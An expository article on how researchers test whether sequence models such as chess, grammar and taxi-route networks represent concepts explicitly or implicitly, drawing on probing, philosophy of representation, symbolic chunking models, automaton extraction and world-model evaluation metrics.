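# How to test which concepts a sequence model represents explicitly and which only implicitly

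## What it means to represent a concept explicitly or implicitly

A sequence model assigns probabilities to the next symbol given the symbols so far, which are called the *prefix*. The symbols may be words, chess moves, the turns of a taxi route or the notes of a melody. Most sequence models today are neural networks, which compute these probabilities by passing the prefix through a series of layers. The vector that such a network computes at a given layer and position is called a *hidden state*.

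A network trained only to predict the next move in chess games is given strings such as "e4 e5 Nf3", not board positions. But the legal moves depend on where the pieces stand, so a network that rarely predicts an illegal move behaves as if it kept track of the pieces' positions. It may have a distinct internal state for "there is a knight on f3", or it may rely on looser regularities, such as which moves tend to follow which. As a first approximation, the concept is explicit if the network has that distinct state and implicit if it only shows the behaviour, though both terms need much more precise definitions before anyone can test for them.

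Here, a *concept* is a function of the prefix whose value a researcher can label. In chess, for example, "there is a knight on f3" takes a list of moves and returns yes or no. The definition excludes anything the prefix does not determine, such as a player's strength, which a researcher can only estimate from the moves.

Chess and similar domains are convenient because a short program can compute the true value of the concept at every position of every game. The same is true of a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that moves from one to another with each symbol it reads, because its transition table determines the state after any string. On a street map, the starting point and the turns determine the location. In written music, a sharp sign normally holds until the end of the bar, so the pitch of a later note depends on what came before it. By contrast, human annotators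 disagree about concepts such as sarcasm in prose, so if a test for sarcasm comes out negative, it is hard to say whether the labels, the test or the model is at fault. A researcher can also check the test itself by running it on a small system built by hand that certainly represents a concept in a given form.

### Why the presence of information is a weak claim

In a symbolic domain, finding information about a concept in a model's hidden states shows very little, for a mathematical reason. Much early work looked for such information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, describes many findings of this kind from 2016 to 2019 and adds that researchers still need to consider carefully what they show.

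Write X for the prefix, C for the value of the concept and H for the hidden state. The mutual information I(C; H) measures, in bits, how much uncertainty about C disappears once one learns H. Because the network computes H from X, the data-processing inequality applies:

I(C; H) ≤ I(C; X)

No computation on the prefix can produce more information about a concept than the prefix already contains. In chess, the list of moves determines the content of all 64 squares, so the prefix already contains all the information about the board. Any hidden state that preserves the prefix contains the same information. So does a copy of the move list, or the list encrypted with a reversible cipher. The hidden state of an untrained network with random weights typically does too, provided that the network maps different prefixes to different vectors. All of these contain the information about where the knight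 is, even though nothing has computed its position.

Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, draws the same lesson for language models. In a deterministic model, the complete input constrains everything that follows, so the interesting question is how the model organises and uses information it already has. Sion used small symbolic worlds to look for traces of the paths a model did not choose. One exploratory test had a flaw of this kind, because a decoder that could identify the chosen candidate could infer the unchosen one by elimination, even if the hidden state held no separate record of it.

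Experiments also show that hidden states can preserve much of their input. In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) added random noise to the hidden states of image and language models, then searched for an input whose own hidden state matched the noisy one. They measured the damage by correlation distance, one minus the correlation coefficient. In the lower and middle layers of VGG19, an image-recognition network, the search recovered the original picture to within a distance of 0.1 even after noise had moved the hidden state by 0.7. The search could also recover texts from heavily disturbed states of language models. The samples were small, 64 images and 64 texts, and recovery was worse in the upper layers of the image models. But if so much of the input survives deliberate damage, a thorough search would probably recover something from any ordinary hidden state.

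The search tries out inputs, running each one through the network and adjusting it until the match is close. Applied to a chess model, it would at best recover the list of moves. Somebody would then have to replay the game to find out that a knight stands on f3, so almost all the work of finding the knight would take place outside the model.

### The forms of recoverability

It is more useful to ask how much work remains to read the concept. The possible answers are the *forms of recoverability*, ordered roughly from most work to least.

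In the most implicit case, a concept shows only in the model's outputs. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's well-known example is a chess program that someone might describe as thinking it should get its queen out early. The description fits the program's play, but there may be no part of the program that contains that aim. Likewise, a sequence model may give almost no probability to chess moves from f3 whenever that square is empty. An observer may infer that the model is sensitive to what is on f3, but this describes only the model's behaviour and leaves open how the model produces it.

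The next forms concern hidden states, which researchers usually examine with a *probe*, a small classifier or regressor trained to predict the concept from the hidden state. A nonlinear readout can do more than add up the numbers in the hidden state. For instance, it can multiply two of them. The first probes to recover the board from Othello-GPT, a network trained on move lists from the board game Othello, were nonlinear. A linear readout uses only a weighted sum of the numbers, which it may compare with a threshold. For example, an automaton's accepting state is linearly readable if 0.8 times one number minus 0.6 times another is positive exactly when the automaton is in that state.

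Sometimes a single *unit*, one coordinate that a researcher can read alone, is enough. Barez and colleagues recount that early studies of text models found individual neurons that track whether the text is inside quotation marks or brackets. Units can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the original network's hidden states as sums of a few elements from a large dictionary.

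The most explicit form of representation is a stored symbol. For example, a conventional chess program keeps an array with one entry per square. If a knight is on f3, the entry for f3 holds the code for a knight, so reading that entry is enough to identify the piece.

### Two bits in three arrangements

The difference between these forms does not depend on size or on any peculiarity of neural networks. It already appears with two numbers.

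Let a and b be independent fair coin flips with values +1 and −1, and let the concept x be +1 if they differ and −1 if they agree. Suppose the hidden state is the pair (a, b). It determines x completely, so the mutual information is at its maximum of one bit, but no linear readout can recover x. Such a readout would need weights v and w and a threshold t such that va + wb exceeds t exactly when the flips differ. The two cases in which they differ require v − w > t and −v + w > t, which add to 0 > 2t, so t must be negative. The two cases in which they agree require v + w ≤ t and −v − w ≤ t, which add to 0 ≤ 2t, so t cannot be negative, a contradiction. A linear readout can get at most three of the four cases right, for example with the rule "differ if a − b is greater than 1", which misses the case a = −1, b = +1. The product ab gets all four right, since it is −1 exactly when the flips differ.

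Now let the network store a and x instead, but mixed together. The first coordinate is (a + x)/√2 and the second is (a − x)/√2.

| a | b | x | (a + x)/√2 | (a − x)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | √2 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | √2 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | −√2 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −√2 | 0 |

The amount of information is the same as before, because a and x determine b, which equals −ax. But x now equals a weighted sum of the coordinates, (first − second)/√2. A single coordinate is still not enough. The first is zero in two of the four cases, and x is −1 in one of these and +1 in the other, so a rule that uses only this coordinate can't tell them apart. The best threshold on either coordinate gets x right in three of the four cases.

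If the network stored the unmixed pair (a, x), the second coordinate alone would give x. All three arrangements contain the same two bits, so a measure of information cannot distinguish them. But recovering x requires a nonlinear readout in the first arrangement, only a linear readout in the mixed one, and only a single unit in the last.

For readouts of the hidden state, the forms are nested, so a concept that can be read from a single unit can also be read by a linear probe, and any concept a linear probe can read is also within reach of a nonlinear one. This is because a single unit is a weighted sum in which all the other weights are zero, and a weighted sum is a simple case of the functions that a nonlinear probe can compute.

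A representation can be symbolic for one concept and fairly opaque for a closely related one. Suppose a toy chess program stores the content of each square in two bits: 00 for an empty square, 01 for a knight, 10 for a bishop and 11 for a pawn. The program can look up the content directly as a symbol. But the concept "a minor piece stands here", which is true of knights and bishops, holds exactly when the two bits differ, and a linear probe on the bits can classify at most three of the four codes correctly.

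The ladder fails in a more important way when we consider the model's outputs. In the mixed arrangement, a last layer could sum the two coordinates and divide by √2 to obtain a, and the model could predict the next symbol from a alone. A linear probe would still read x perfectly, but changing x while keeping a fixed would not change the prediction. Conversely, a model that holds the plain pair (a, b) could multiply the two in its last layer and predict from the product. All its predictions would then depend on x, although no linear probe on the pair could find x. Sion states the general principle that information a researcher can recover need not affect the model's choice. Testing whether it does requires an *intervention*, a deliberate change to the hidden state.

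A failed readout is also hard to interpret. In the main test by Sion, the probe identified the unchosen paths in both worlds of a matched pair in only 2.0 per cent of cases, while a baseline that used just the text and the observed choice managed 19.5 per cent. The input therefore evidently contained some of the relevant information. The hidden states may have lost it, or they may have kept it in a form that the probe could not read, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

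### Accounts of "explicit" in philosophy and neuroscience

Psychologists often call a person's knowledge explicit if the person can report it, an older use of the word that can mislead when applied to sequence models. Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, distinguishes this sense from a second one, in which a content is explicit inside a system. Much of what the human visual system processes never reaches awareness, so nobody can report it, but it may still be explicitly represented there. A network that outputs only chess moves cannot report anything, so only the second sense applies to it.

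The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn gave what Steiner calls the classical answer. They hold that a content is explicit if a distinct physical item in the system encodes it by its form, as the letters on a page encode a word. Fodor called this encoding by "syntactical" features. The chess program's array entry is a clear example. Pylyshyn's version requires a mapping between rules written in some standard notation and physical states of the system. Steiner objects that this version doesn't specify what kind of mapping is needed, or whether a content is still explicit when the same physical item also encodes other contents.

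Such sharing is common in neural networks. Steiner distinguishes local storage, where each content has its own carrier, from distributed storage, where a content is spread over many small parts, and superpositional storage, where the same parts store several contents at once. The mixed arrangement of a and x is a small case of superposition, since each coordinate carries something of both. On a strict reading of the classical view, x is not explicit there. But Steiner notes that the separateness Fodor demands could in principle be functional instead of physical, so a defender of the classical view might accept the direction "first coordinate minus second" as a separate item.

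Dennett drew the distinction differently in his 1982 essay *Styles of Mental Representation*, which Spitzer (2016) discusses at length in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*. An explicit representation is a physical object in the system that has a meaning and that the system can use. An implicit representation follows logically from explicit ones. For example, a system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "all donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears. Dennett called the remaining kind "tacit" and gave the example of a pocket calculator. It has what he called a "dispositional competence to produce explicit answers to explicit questions", but it does not look up a stored rule that two and two make four. Its circuits work in accordance with arithmetic. If the calculator did consult a table of sums, the entries would be explicit representations.

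The content of the square f3 follows from the move list only together with the rules of chess. If a network stored both the moves and the rules, the board would be implicit in Dennett's sense. If it stored the moves and its weights operated in accordance with the rules without storing them, the rules would be tacit. Most people who say that a network represents a concept "only implicitly" seem to mean something closer to Dennett's "tacit" than to his "implicit".

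Whether tacit representations are representations at all is disputed. Female crickets find males by their song, with the help of an ear structure tuned to the right frequency, and the philosopher Andy Clark sees nothing there worth calling an internal representation. Spitzer disagrees, using the philosopher Fred Dretske's definition, under which a state represents something if it carries information about it and has the function of doing so. Smoke carries information about fire but does not represent it, because carrying that information is not its function. The calculator's circuits, and arguably the cricket's body, meet both conditions. Spitzer deliberately uses "information" in its everyday sense, which limits how firm the argument can be, and critics may fairly reply that the argument applies the word "representation" too broadly, to any mechanism that does its job.

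The cognitive scientist David Kirsh argued that a content is more explicit the less computation a system needs to extract it, which shifted attention away from the form of the representation. The numeral 56 gives the number at once, whereas "7 × 8" requires a multiplication. On this view, explicitness is a matter of degree and depends on the system, since a reader who has memorised the multiplication table needs almost no computation for "7 × 8". *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) takes up Kirsh's terms, the structural view and the process view, and proposes a position between them that treats explicitness as continuous but still places a requirement on structure.

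Neuroscientists who study vision often use a more specific criterion. They call a property of an image, such as the identity of the object in it, explicit in a population of neurons if comparing a weighted sum of the neurons' responses with a threshold recovers it. They usually justify this on the grounds that a downstream neuron could do roughly this much in one step. The same reasoning applies to artificial networks, whose layers also begin with weighted sums. In effect, the criterion treats a property as explicit if recovering it takes little computation, and it counts weighted sums, but not products, as little computation.

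In the two-bit example, whether x counts as explicit depends on that list. By linear readability, x is not explicit in the plain pair (a, b). But for a device that can multiply in one step, the product takes no more steps than a subtraction, so by Kirsh's measure x is about as explicit in the plain pair as in the mixed one. A linear probe is therefore a good test of explicitness only to the extent that the operations the rest of the system can do easily are weighted sums.

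Onoo and colleagues leave the choice of readout open. They write π for a readout procedure and define a hidden state h as a representation of a signal s exactly when π(h) = s, regardless of what caused the state. They are arguing against the view that a neural state represents whatever stimulus produced it, which has trouble with error. If a person sees a rope and reports a snake, then on that view the state still represents a rope. On the readout definition, the state represents a snake, and it misrepresents the scene because the readout differs from the truth. Similarly, if the readout from a chess model gives "knight on f3" two moves after the knight's capture, one can call the state wrong about the board, provided that the readout can be used to tell boards apart in other cases. That condition is weak as they formulate it, since two correctly read inputs with different true values satisfy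 it. In practice a researcher would want the readout to be accurate over many games.

Because the definition does not limit how elaborate π may be, with a strong enough π everything represents everything it determines. For example, if π recovers the move list by search and then replays the game, every hidden state that preserves the prefix represents every square. The definition also does not require the system itself to contain π or anything like it, so a decoder that researchers train on brain recordings qualifies as π, and so would any probe. Dretske's condition is stricter. An x that a probe can read but that plays no part in the model's predictions carries information without an evident function, so it would probably not count as a representation on his definition.

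The disagreement is therefore partly about x and partly about the word "explicit". Given the mixed pair of coordinates, a strict follower of Fodor would call x implicit, a visual neuroscientist would call it explicit, and Dretske would first ask what the model does with x, although all three could agree on every number in the table. "Explicit" and "implicit" are relative terms, and a claim that uses them becomes testable once it specifies how the concept can be recovered. For example, we can test whether a linear readout recovers the knight on f3 from a given layer, or whether a single unit does.

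## Models that store their abstractions as symbols

Some models store what they have learned as a readable list of entries. A researcher can check whether such a model represents a category as a stored symbol by looking for it in the list. Neural networks keep no such list. Several methods can produce one from a trained network, but it is unclear how much of that list was already in the network.

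### A category with and without an entry

Consider a sequence that repeats a, then b or c with equal chance, then d, as in "a b d a c d a c d a b d". A table of next-symbol probabilities is enough to predict it:

| Current symbol | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| d | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No predictor can do better on this sequence, because the only uncertainty left is the coin flip after a. The rows for b and c are identical, so a clustering algorithm that compares rows will group the two symbols, but the table itself has no entry for that group.

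A learner that stores "a X d, with X = b or c" does have an entry that groups b and c. It assigns exactly the same probabilities as the table, so their predictions on this sequence would not distinguish them. They would differ in how they adapt if the sequence changed so that b led to e. The table would need only a new row for b, but the learner that stores X has a single prediction for both symbols, so it would first have to remove b from X.

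Clustering by context can turn several layers of categories that are implicit in the data into explicit labels. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026) describes an algorithm that groups short strings by the contexts they occur in, replaces each string with its group's label, and repeats the procedure on the labels. The paper proves that this recovers the hidden categories of an artificial grammar in which every hidden symbol can expand into several alternative strings.

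### How the hierarchical variable learning model works

Programmers chose the symbols in older symbolic programs, and Wu (2025), in *From Dionysius Emerges Apollo*, counts this dependence on the programmer among the main weaknesses of the approach. *Building, Reusing, and Generalizing Abstract Representations from Concrete Sequences* (Wu, Dayan and colleagues, 2024) describes the hierarchical variable learning model (HVM), which builds its own list of symbols from the sequence. Each symbol is either a chunk, which is a recurring string, or a variable, which is a set of interchangeable chunks.

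HVM starts with single symbols and parses the sequence from left to right. At each point it takes the longest stored chunk that matches the upcoming symbols, then continues where that chunk ends. It stores chunks with a common beginning on one branch of a tree, so it can search along a branch instead of checking every stored chunk. While parsing, it counts how often each chunk occurs and how often one chunk follows another.

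HVM then uses these counts to propose new chunks, joining two neighbouring chunks if they occur together significantly more often than they would if they were independent (at p = 0.05). In 3,000 symbols of the a-X-d sequence, for instance, b would directly follow a about 167 times if the two were independent, but it does so about 500 times, so "a b" is a candidate.

The rule for variables also works on pairs. HVM lists the chunks significantly associated with a preceding "a" and those significantly associated with a following "d", then takes the chunks that appear on both lists. If these chunks are numerous and frequent enough, HVM groups them into a variable and stores the whole pattern as a new chunk. Here both lists contain "b" and "c", so the variable is X and the new chunk is "a X d". HVM then parses the sequence again with its expanded chunk list, deletes the entries it did not use,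 and repeats. Later chunks can contain earlier variables, so the entries become more abstract with each round.

In an example from the paper, parsing the string 010021002112000 with the stored chunks 0, 1, 21, 211, 12 and 2112 splits it into eleven pieces. With the chunks 0100, 000 and 21v, where v is either 00 or 12, it splits into four: 0100, 2100, 2112 and 000.

The rule for variables also determines how HVM treats a new symbol e. If e has occurred only after a, HVM does not admit it to X, so the rule gives no basis for predicting d next, though a person might well guess it. But if e has often occurred in "a e h" and, elsewhere, in "k e d", the pairs "a e" and "e d" both pass the test, and e joins X even though "a e d" has never occurred. The rule can therefore generalise to unseen combinations, but it can also be wrong, because the two pairs do not show that e fits between a and d.

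Whether HVM then accepts e in other patterns depends on the order of learning. If it had built "f X g" from the existing variable, it would accept "f e g" at once. If it had formed a second variable from the symbols between f and g, it would not accept "f e g", because it merges two variables only when they have the same neighbours on both sides. Two copies of HVM could have variables with the same members b and c, make the same predictions about them, and still differ on whether they accept "f e g".

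### How well HVM performs

Wu and colleagues first tested HVM on artificial sequences. Their generator starts with a few basic symbols, ten in the example they plot. At each step it adds either an object, which joins two to five existing items, or a category, which is a choice among two to five objects. They compared HVM with the hierarchical chunking model (HCM), a predecessor that learns chunks but no variables, and LZ78, a standard compression algorithm that builds a dictionary of strings. On sequences of 1,000 symbols, HVM's parse was about as short as the true one and much shorter than those of HCM and LZ78. However, the data suited HVM, which can only discover variables that stand between two chunks, because the generator never puts a category at either end of an object.

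The results on real text were more mixed. On 1,000-character snippets of speech to children, HVM cut the length to 36 per cent of the original, compared with 51 per cent for HCM and 38 per cent for LZ78. On the other three kinds of text (the British National Corpus, books and film subtitles), LZ78 produced the shortest result but needed a far larger dictionary, with 0.34 to 0.39 entries per character of text against 0.06 to 0.12 for HVM. HVM beat HCM on length and likelihood for all four kinds of text.

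The likelihood figures are hard to interpret, though, because Wu and colleagues' formula multiplies the probabilities of the parsed chunks but has no factor for which member filled a variable. A learner that parsed the whole a-X-d sequence as repetitions of "a X d" would give its only chunk a probability of one, and so a code length of zero bits, although each repetition contains one bit of uncertainty. Part of HVM's advantage over HCM may come from this omission. The same may be true of its advantage in parsed length, which counts pieces and not the information needed to restore the text.

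A recall experiment also compared HVM with people. The 112 participants had to recall sequences of twelve colours, written here as letters. For 40 training trials, a control group saw the fixed sequence BADF DCBF FEDB, while the other group saw BXDF DXBF FXDB, with A, C or E equally likely at each X. Both groups then saw DXBF FXDB BXFD, which overlaps with the training sequence only at the variable positions. The group trained with the variable recalled the new sequences faster. HVM's negative log-likelihood (a measure of how improbable the model finds a sequence) correlated with recall time at 0.86 in training and 0.7 in the transfer block.

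These high correlations are weak evidence that people store a variable as HVM does. HCM, which has no variables, also assigned the transfer sequences a higher probability after the variable training than after the control training. So a learner can show the difference between the groups without an entry for X.

GPT-2 and several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, given the earlier sequences as a prompt, showed no such difference. Wu and colleagues conclude that language models transfer abstract variables less well than people do. However, the models are old, and their tokens can span several letters, so the variable may not have had its own token. The test also covers only what a model picks up from a prompt, not what it learns in training. *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) followed GPT-2 through training and found that behaviour common to a whole class of verbs appeared as soon as any verb-specific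 behaviour did, so a network with no list of categories can evidently act on a category early in training.

### Scoring a stored list against the true grammar

When the grammar that generated the data is known, one can score a stored list directly. Precision is the share of stored entries that are in the grammar, and recall is the share of the grammar's entries that the learner has stored. The grammar of the a-X-d sequence has two entries, the category X = {b, c} and the pattern "a X d". Four possible lists would score as follows if only identical entries counted:

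| Stored list | Precision | Recall | What the score misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = {b, c}; a X d; a b; d a | 2/4 | 2/2 | The extra strings do recur in the data |
| X = {b, c}; X d a | 1/2 | 1/2 | "X d a" repeats to give the same sequence, apart from the ends |
| a b d; a c d | 0/2 | 0/2 | The list yields the right strings, but without a category |
| X = {b, c, e}; a X d | 0/2 | 0/2 | X has both true members and one false one |

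The second list should score higher. A fair procedure specifies in advance which differences to ignore, such as variable names or where a repeating pattern starts, and rewrites both lists in a common form before comparing them. It should match entries one to one, so that three versions of the same pattern do not count as three successes.

The third list shows why patterns and categories need separate scores. It scores perfectly if we compare only the strings its entries produce, yet it has no entry for X. Categories are better scored by comparing their members. The variable in the last list has a member precision of 2/3 and a member recall of 1. HVM's rule also tends to include false members. Wu and colleagues prove that if HVM has already learned a true category's neighbours and members, and parses them as the grammar generated them, the variable it proposes will contain every true member,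 but the proof does not rule out false ones.

Researchers can also compare whole grammars by generating many strings from the stored list, counting how many the true grammar allows, and then doing the reverse. Finite automata can be compared exactly, because each has a unique smallest equivalent, apart from the names of its states. For context-free grammars, which allow nesting of any depth, no algorithm can decide equivalence in every case, so the comparison has to rely on samples.

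Wu and colleagues do not score HVM's entries against the true ones, because several grammars can generate the same data and so no learner can be sure of finding the original. This is a good argument against counting only identical entries. But in a small grammar one can still score entries up to equivalence, which would show whether HVM's short parses come from the right categories, something parsed length alone cannot show.

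### Grouping prefixes by their futures

Computational mechanics, a branch of the physics of complex systems, defines categories independently of any particular learner. *Tools for network dynamics* defines two pasts as belonging to the same *causal state* if they have the same conditional distribution of futures. Prefixes p and q are therefore in the same state exactly when P(future | p) = P(future | q). The causal states and the transitions between them form an ε-machine, which *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) describes as the unique optimal predictor of minimal size.

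The a-X-d sequence has three causal states: one for prefixes that end in a, one for those that end in b or c, and one for those that end in d. The second state explicitly represents the category X, which was only implicit in the four-row table.

Causal states are defined by whole futures, not only by the next symbol. Suppose that "b d" always leads to e and "c d" always leads to f. Clustering the next-symbol rows would merge b and c, since d always follows both, but they belong to different causal states because their futures differ from the second symbol on. HVM's variables also differ from causal states, because members of a variable must share their preceding chunk as well as their following one. If b occurred only in "a b d" and c only in "k c d", and the sequence continued in the same way after both, b and c would lead to the same causal state but would not form a variable.

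Nobody observes complete futures, and two estimated distributions are almost never exactly equal, so a researcher has to choose how far to look ahead and how much difference to tolerate. These choices affect the number of states. The states may also differ from those of the process that generated the data. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small neural networks on sequences from a source that moves at random among four hidden states and emits a symbol from each. The symbols give only partial information about the state, so the best predictor has to keep a probability for each of the four, and these probabilities can take many more than four combinations of values.

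### Extracting symbols from a trained network

The same idea applies to neural networks. In the early 1990s, researchers grouped the hidden states of recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which update a single state vector with each symbol they read. They treated each group as one state of an automaton and recorded which group followed which.

Kolen warned in *Fool's Gold* that such automata may be products of the grouping. He described a point that rotates at constant speed, which an observer records at regular intervals as left (l) or right (r) of a line. Points rotating at different speeds produce runs of r's and l's of nearly equal length, which together form a context-free language. If the observer uses three regions, the same points produce a language that no context-free grammar can describe, so the choice of regions changes the system's apparent complexity. Kolen also constructed a small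 network in which a thousand nearly identical states spread over the whole available space within fifty steps. Two states should count as the same only if they give the same outputs for all future inputs, but however finely one divides that space, states in the same region will eventually behave differently.

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) describes a method that refines its grouping of a network's states as it runs. The networks read a string and accept or reject it. An algorithm called L* queries the network on chosen strings and builds the smallest automaton that fits the outputs. The method checks this automaton against a second one, derived from a very coarse grouping of the network's states. When the two classify a string differently, the method runs the string through the network to find out which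 is wrong. If the L* automaton is wrong, L* revises it; otherwise, the method splits one of the groups.

The method recovered the correct automaton for each of seven standard test languages in under two seconds, and exactly the target language for 36 of 54 randomly generated languages. An older approach, which splits each dimension of the state vector in half, often produced more than 60,000 states and no complete automaton within 1,000 seconds. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) also obtained faithful automata for all the standard languages, by merging states instead.

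Weiss and colleagues can partly answer Kolen, because each state in their final automaton reflects a difference in how the network treats actual strings, not an arbitrary division. But the states need not correspond to anything distinct inside the network. Suppose one network accepts strings with an even number of a's by tracking whether the count is odd or even, and another does so by tracking the remainder after division by four. L* looks for the smallest automaton, so it would return the same two states for both. The extracted automaton describes only behaviour, as does a comparison of a model's continuations with a known automaton.

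Methods that group the hidden states directly need a different safeguard, a comparison with an untrained network. Abdullah X divided the hidden states of each trained network into four clusters, matched the clusters to the four true states, and estimated the transitions between them. It measured error as the divergence from the true transition probabilities. When the symbols were highly informative, the error was 0.114 for the trained networks, 0.120 for an untrained network of the same design, and 0.379 for shuffled labels, so most of the improvement over shuffled labels did not depend on training. Most of the true states had a characteristic symbol, and the hidden states of an untrained network preserve enough information about the symbols for clustering to find the true states. With less informative symbols, training reduced the error from 0.271 to 0.221. With the least informative symbols,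 the clusters were no better than random states. Abdullah X also gave the algorithm the correct number of clusters, which a researcher would not normally know.

Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) applied the idea of chunks to neural networks in *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*. For small RNNs, they sort each neuron's activity into a few levels, write the hidden state as a string of level numbers, and merge strings that often occur in succession, much as HVM's predecessor merges symbols. A lookup table from these strings to the current input was always right on the test set. This is weak evidence of learning, since even an untrained RNN may have a distinct state for each symbol. Their comparison of a trained network with an untrained one is more informative. When the same letters had different continuations in different words, the trained network passed through a more diverse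 set of chunks.

Their two methods for large language models depend more on the researcher's choices. The first averages the hidden states at every occurrence of a chosen word, such as "cheese", and keeps the neurons whose values stay close to the average. It needs labels, so it is in effect a probe and can't reveal a symbol that nobody thought to look for. The second needs no labels and learns a dictionary of typical hidden states for each layer of LLaMA-3. They set the dictionary's size at 2,000, and a different size would have given a different list.

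There is little doubt that HVM's entries belong to the model, because it parses with them. Training can force neural networks to use something similar. In codebook models, which Abdullah X contrasts with his own method, the hidden states must be made up of codes from a fixed list, and the later layers compute with those codes. Like HVM's variables, the codes have no names, so in a chess model someone would still have to find out whether a given code stands for a knight on f3 or for an opening in which a knight usually goes there.

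## Testing what a model has learned from its outputs alone

Before searching a chess model for an internal state that represents "there is a knight on f3", a researcher should check that the model's predictions depend on where the pieces stand. If they don't, a probe might still find the knight, but the finding wouldn't explain any of the model's behaviour. The check needs only the model's outputs, so it works for any type of sequence model, including one whose hidden states are private.

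### Why legal next moves are weak evidence

A common test is to give a model the start of a game and count how often its top prediction is a legal move. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that passes this test almost perfectly without any information about the board. In the paper's version of Connect 4, two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and four in a row does not end the game, so the only illegal move is to choose a full column. The model gives every column a probability of 1/7 at every turn. If each column holds 1,000 discs, it predicts a legal move in more than 99 per cent of states.

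Perfect next-move predictions would be strong evidence, because Vafa and colleagues prove that a model that accepts exactly the legal next moves after every possible prefix also accepts exactly the legal continuations of every length. But a model that is nearly right about next moves can be badly wrong about longer continuations. The Myhill–Nerode theorem explains why. In the smallest automaton for a language, any two different states are separated by some continuation that is legal from one and illegal from the other, but that continuation may be long. For one pair of Connect 4 boards, the shortest separating continuation has four moves, and about 8.8 × 10²⁷ continuations of 29 moves are legal from both boards.

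Chess has similar cases. A king that has moved and returned to its starting square can no longer castle. While other pieces stand between the king and the rook, this doesn't affect which next moves are legal, so a model that ignores the king's history can score just as well on a next-move test until the squares between them are empty.

One remedy is to look for the worst cases instead of averaging over typical games. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) built adversaries that play legal chess moves chosen to lead a model into predicting an illegal one. They call a model sound if it never predicts an illegal move. None of the many models they trained was sound, although some training methods and datasets brought models much closer. This kind of search would expose the uniform Connect 4 model as soon as the adversary filled a column.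 It is less suited to testing whether a model treats two routes to the same position alike, because a model could treat them differently and still predict only legal moves.

### Comparing longer continuations

Vafa and colleagues therefore compare what a model accepts after two different prefixes. A model *accepts* a continuation if it gives every symbol in it a probability above a small threshold, ε. Let prefix s₁ lead to state q₁ of the true automaton, and let s₂ lead to q₂. The *true boundary* between the states is the set of minimal continuations that are legal from q₁ but not from q₂. A continuation is minimal if every shorter beginning of it is legal from both states. The *model's boundary* has the same definition, with "accepted after s₁" and "accepted after s₂" in place of "legal from q₁" and "legal from q₂". Two fractions compare the boundaries:

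Boundary recall = the share of the true boundary that the model accepts after s₁ and rejects after s₂

Boundary precision = the share of the model's boundary that is in fact legal from q₁ and illegal from q₂

*Sequence distinction* is the average of these scores over pairs of different states, and it measures whether the model separates prefixes that lead to different states. *Sequence compression* tests whether the model accepts the same continuations after two prefixes that lead to the same state. The true boundary for such a pair is empty, so recall is undefined, and precision is 1 if the model's boundary is also empty and 0 otherwise. The approach resembles grouping prefixes into causal states, except that it compares which continuations are possible, not how probable they are.

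A small board shows how the scores work. Suppose it has two columns, L and R, which hold two discs each. After the move L, column L has one space left and column R has two. The reverse is true after the move R. Both boards allow L and R next, so the legal next moves do not distinguish them. The minimal continuations that are legal after L but not after R are RR, LRR and RLR. Each puts two discs into column R, which only the first board has room for. RRL is also legal only from the first board, but it is not minimal because it begins with RR.

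A model that always accepts both moves passes the next-move test on these two boards. But it accepts RR, LRR and RLR after either prefix, so it doesn't separate the boards on any of the three, and its recall is 0. Its compression is still perfect because it treats all prefixes the same, so high compression is weak evidence that a model has learned the boards unless distinction is also high.

Now take a model with a short memory, which rejects a column only if the last two moves were both in that column:

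| Continuation | Legal after L | Legal after R | Short-memory model after L | Short-memory model after R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | yes | no | accepts | rejects |
| LRR | yes | no | accepts | accepts |
| RLR | yes | no | accepts | accepts |

This model separates the boards on one of the three continuations, RR, so its recall is 1/3. RR is also the only member of the model's own boundary, so its precision is 1. The model fails on compression because it treats the prefixes LR and RL differently, although both lead to the same board, with one disc in each column. It accepts RR after RL but rejects it after LR, where it would make three R's in a row. RR is illegal in both cases, since column R has only one space left, but the compression score counts only the inconsistency.

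### The taxi study

The main experiment by Vafa and colleagues used taxi rides in Manhattan from early 2014. They placed each ride's pick-up and drop-off points on a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence consisted of an origin, a destination, a list of compass directions and an end symbol. One dataset used the shortest route for each ride (120 million symbols). A second used the shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, to imitate traffic (1.7 billion). The third replaced the rides with random walks through the city (4.7 billion).

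Three transformers, the type of network behind most language models, were trained from scratch to predict the next symbol. The shortest-paths model had 89 million parameters and the other two had 1.5 billion each. All three found valid routes for 96 to 99 per cent of new pairs of origin and destination, and 97 per cent of the routes from the shortest-paths model were the shortest possible.

The table compares two older tests with the new scores. The next-move test counts how many top predictions are legal turns. The state probe is a linear probe that predicts the current intersection from the last layer. For compression and distinction, a state is the current intersection paired with the destination.

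| Model | Next-move test | State probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained transformer | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| True map | 1.00 | not applicable | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

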